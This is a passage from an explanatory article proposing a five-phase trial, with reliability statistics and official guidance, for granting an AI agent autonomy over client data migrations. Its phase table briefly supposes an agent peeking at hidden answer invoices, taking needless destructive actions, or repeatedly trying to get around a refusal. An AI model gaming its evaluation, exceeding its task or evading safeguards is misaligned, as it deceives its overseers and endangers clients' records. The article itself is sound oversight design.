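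The 30 clients may also resemble each other. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, offers methods for this problem. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, it distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. If all 30 clients use the same accounting software, the record supports a claim about clients with that software but provides little evidence about the rest.

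Rabanser and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. For a general-purpose agent, nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what mix of requests the agent will receive or what the operating conditions are. But the company can settle all three for its own migrations. It can write down its definition of failure before the trial, pick past migrations at random from its files, and keep the model, harness and permissions fixed.

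### A trial in five phases

The thresholds in this table are illustrative. A company should derive its own from what its failures cost.

| Phase | Access | Measures | Condition for moving on | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past migrations | Disposable copies of old data | Match with hidden invoices, agreement between repeated runs | 60 different clients' migrations, all correct | Any attempt to read the hidden invoices ends the trial |
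| 2. Work alongside staff, without effect | A read-only copy of current data, its own folder | Disagreements with staff, and who was right | 30 migrations with no serious error | A serious error that staff avoided |
| 3. Changes to a copy | Full rights in a copy that also receives staff's new changes | Totals, invoices, restored backups, needless deletions | 30 migrations with no lost change | A destructive action that the task didn't require |
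| 4. Live changes behind checkpoints | The separate, limited logins for stages 1 to 9 | Interventions, errors found within 90 days, planted errors caught | 60 migrations with no serious error before review, 80% of planted errors caught | A lost record, a wrong invoice, or repeated attempts to get around a refusal |
| 5. Unattended work on reversible stages | The same logins; staff keep stages 10 and 12 | Random audits, errors at the final check before billing | None, since wider access needs a new trial | A failed restore, or errors in over 2% of audited field maps |

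Replaying past migrations takes few resources, and the company can do it whenever it likes. However, those migrations contain human mistakes, so a specialist has to investigate each mismatch before counting it against the agent.

Having the agent work alongside staff is awkward when the stages are interdependent. If the agent continues from its own field map, its later work soon has little in common with the staff's. If the company gives it the staff's map after stage 3, it never has to deal with the results of its own decisions. The first option is better, with the comparison limited to the field map and the final invoices. Staff should also finish their own map before they see the agent's, or they may simply agree with it.

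Phase 3 is the first time the agent can do damage and the first time its data changes while it works. In phase 4, the agent may get credit for its reviewers' work. If reviewers catch nine errors in ten, an agent that often makes mistakes could still finish with 60 correct migrations. The condition for unattended work must therefore count serious errors in what the agent submitted, before anyone corrected it. The planted errors show whether the reviewers were looking closely enough for that count to be reliable.

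An agent that passes all four phases has 180 clean migrations, but only the last 60 were live. Those 60 support a failure rate below 5%, which is low enough if a failure loses less than 200 hours, again assuming that each run saves ten. The company can keep the loss below that limit in stages 1 to 9, because the old database and the backup still exist. It can't in stage 12, so it doesn't let the agent run that stage.

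### When earlier evidence lapses

At ten migrations a month, phases 2 to 4 take a year, plus a 90-day wait for late errors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 three months after Opus 4.5. In a trial this long, a newer model can easily replace the one being tested before the trial ends, and other parts of the system change too.

| Change | Why the old record no longer applies | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
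| New model | It may fail on different tasks, even if it fails less often | Phase 1 |
| New harness | The same model can perform very differently | Phase 1 |
| New tool | The agent has never had the chance to misuse it | Phase 3 |
| Wider permission | Actions that the database used to block now take effect | Phase 3 |
| New kind of task | The earlier clients came from a different population | Phase 1 |

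The company could reasonably shorten the later phases after a small change, since a minor update rarely alters everything. But it can't tell how much has changed until it has run some tests.

A regression test is a fixed set of tasks that an earlier version passed, which the company reruns after every change. The 60 replayed migrations would work, with a new test added for every mistake found later. If the company required a perfect score, it would often reject a good version, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 60 tasks. A perfect score is also weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails 2% of the time has a 30% chance of passing all 60. Regression tests can therefore detect large drops in reliability, but the company needs another way to detect small ones.

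The organization using an agent also needs a way to detect changes it didn't make. A supplier may update a model without warning, or a client may change a date format. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals because reliability can decline unnoticed as the agent's surroundings change.

Continued sampling partly meets both needs. Suppose ten migrations produce 200 field maps a month, and a specialist spends about three hours checking 20 of them at random. If an update raises the share of bad maps to 10%, the specialist has an 88% chance of finding at least one within a month. If it raises the share to 3%, the chance is 46% in one month and 84% in three. Checking larger samples in the weeks after a known change would help the specialist find bad maps sooner.

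The company should withdraw autonomy on much weaker evidence than it needed to grant it. One serious failure in 60 runs is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 9%. But going back a phase adds a few hours of review per migration, while a second failure could take hundreds of hours to deal with. The company may also be able to find the cause of the failure. Once it has fixed the harness or the instructions, the count of clean runs starts again, because the setup has changed. Harmless failures, such as a run that stops and asks for help, shouldn't send the agent back a phase or restart the count, or it would never leave the early phases.

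### What guidance and published practice specify

Almost all the available guidance is in the form of principles. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a sandboxed pilot into production. They also want requirements to rise with the agent's autonomy, but they don't propose any minimum scores.

The failure rates they do cite come from other industries. Aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and the strictest level of an industrial safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. By the rule above, showing these rates from clean runs alone would take three billion flight hours for the first and about 300,000 runs for the second. These industries can't rely on trials, so their standards also regulate how engineers design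 a system and the conditions in which it may operate. The company's nearest equivalent is limiting an agent's permissions.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same team, gives a figure of five runs per task. That is enough to compare agents' consistency over many tasks, but far too few to accept an agent for a particular task, because five runs without a failure only support the claim that the failure rate is below 45%.

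Singapore has the most detailed official advice on agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to judge each use by the likelihood and impact of errors. Likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy and the task's complexity, and impact on factors such as access to sensitive data and whether actions are reversible. IMDA recommends testing whole workflows repeatedly in realistic settings, including whether the agent asks for approval when its rules require it. Organisations should then extend the agent's use gradually, starting with experienced users, trusted tools or lower-risk systems, and keep testing for drift. IMDA lets each organisation decide how much remaining risk is tolerable. It is also developing separate guidelines for testing agents, according to *Singapore Launches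 New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a release from MDDI, the responsible ministry.

NIST's work is mostly about standards and measurement. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) outlines plans for voluntary guidelines and research on security, identity and how agents connect to each other, but sets no thresholds for readiness. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a NIST draft of preliminary practices for testing models and agents. In August, NIST (2026) announced a framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, including agents. This work could help the company run a better trial, but the company would still have to choose its own pass mark.

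A few organisations have published their own rules. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026), the law firm Rajah & Tann's summary of additions to Singapore's framework, describes Dayos, a company whose agent handles internal IT requests. The agent resets passwords by itself, and Dayos audits these actions "biweekly" (which could mean twice a week or every two weeks). For moderately serious problems, the agent proposes a fix and waits for approval. It is not allowed to change anyone's permissions. Dayos thus grants autonomy according to how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could undo it. The summary mentions no success rate at which an action would move from needing approval to being fully automated.

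GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding agents in phases. At first, only its own employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without external tools. According to Rajah & Tann, GovTech used this time to set up central logging and monitoring, test its defences against attacks, fix technical problems and make approvals less tiring. This is the closest published example to the trial above, but it also lacks a failure rate.

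The lack of numbers is partly justified, since a failure rate that is acceptable for password resets would be dangerously high for payments. But an organisation could still publish how it calculated its own threshold, how many runs it required and what happened afterwards. Until some organisations do this, others can't learn whether their own thresholds are too strict or too lax.

### Waiting for evidence or learning from use

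The main argument for waiting is that a trial can easily miss severe failures because they are rare. An agent that destroys a client's records in one migration out of 1,000 has an 84% chance of completing all 180 trial migrations without destroying any. Good results also make people less careful, as IMDA warns, so each month of limited use without failures may weaken the review that keeps the agent's work safe. The agent also puts clients' records at risk to save other people time.

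A company that waits can also get a more dependable agent. OpenAI's models, for example, became far more consistent on business tasks within nine months.

But if the company could save ten hours on each of ten migrations a month, waiting a year would forgo 1,200 hours, as much as three permanent losses at 400 hours each. The company would also learn less. IMDA recommends gradual rollout partly because nobody can foresee every outcome before deployment. A replay of old data won't show, for example, what happens when an employee renames a field halfway through stage 9. When a better model arrives, the record of clean runs no longer counts, but the company can still use the replay set, separate logins, tested backups and experienced reviewers, none of which it would have if it had only waited.

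The case for learning through use is therefore strong for the first nine stages of the migration, where the company can see a failure and reverse it. Starting there early, under review, carries little risk and produces evidence that no benchmark can supply. Both arguments favor leaving the retirement of the old database to a person. A longer trial wouldn't settle whether the agent can be trusted with the deletion, and trying it on a live system could destroy the records. The deletion takes an administrator a few minutes, so leaving it to a person adds almost no work.
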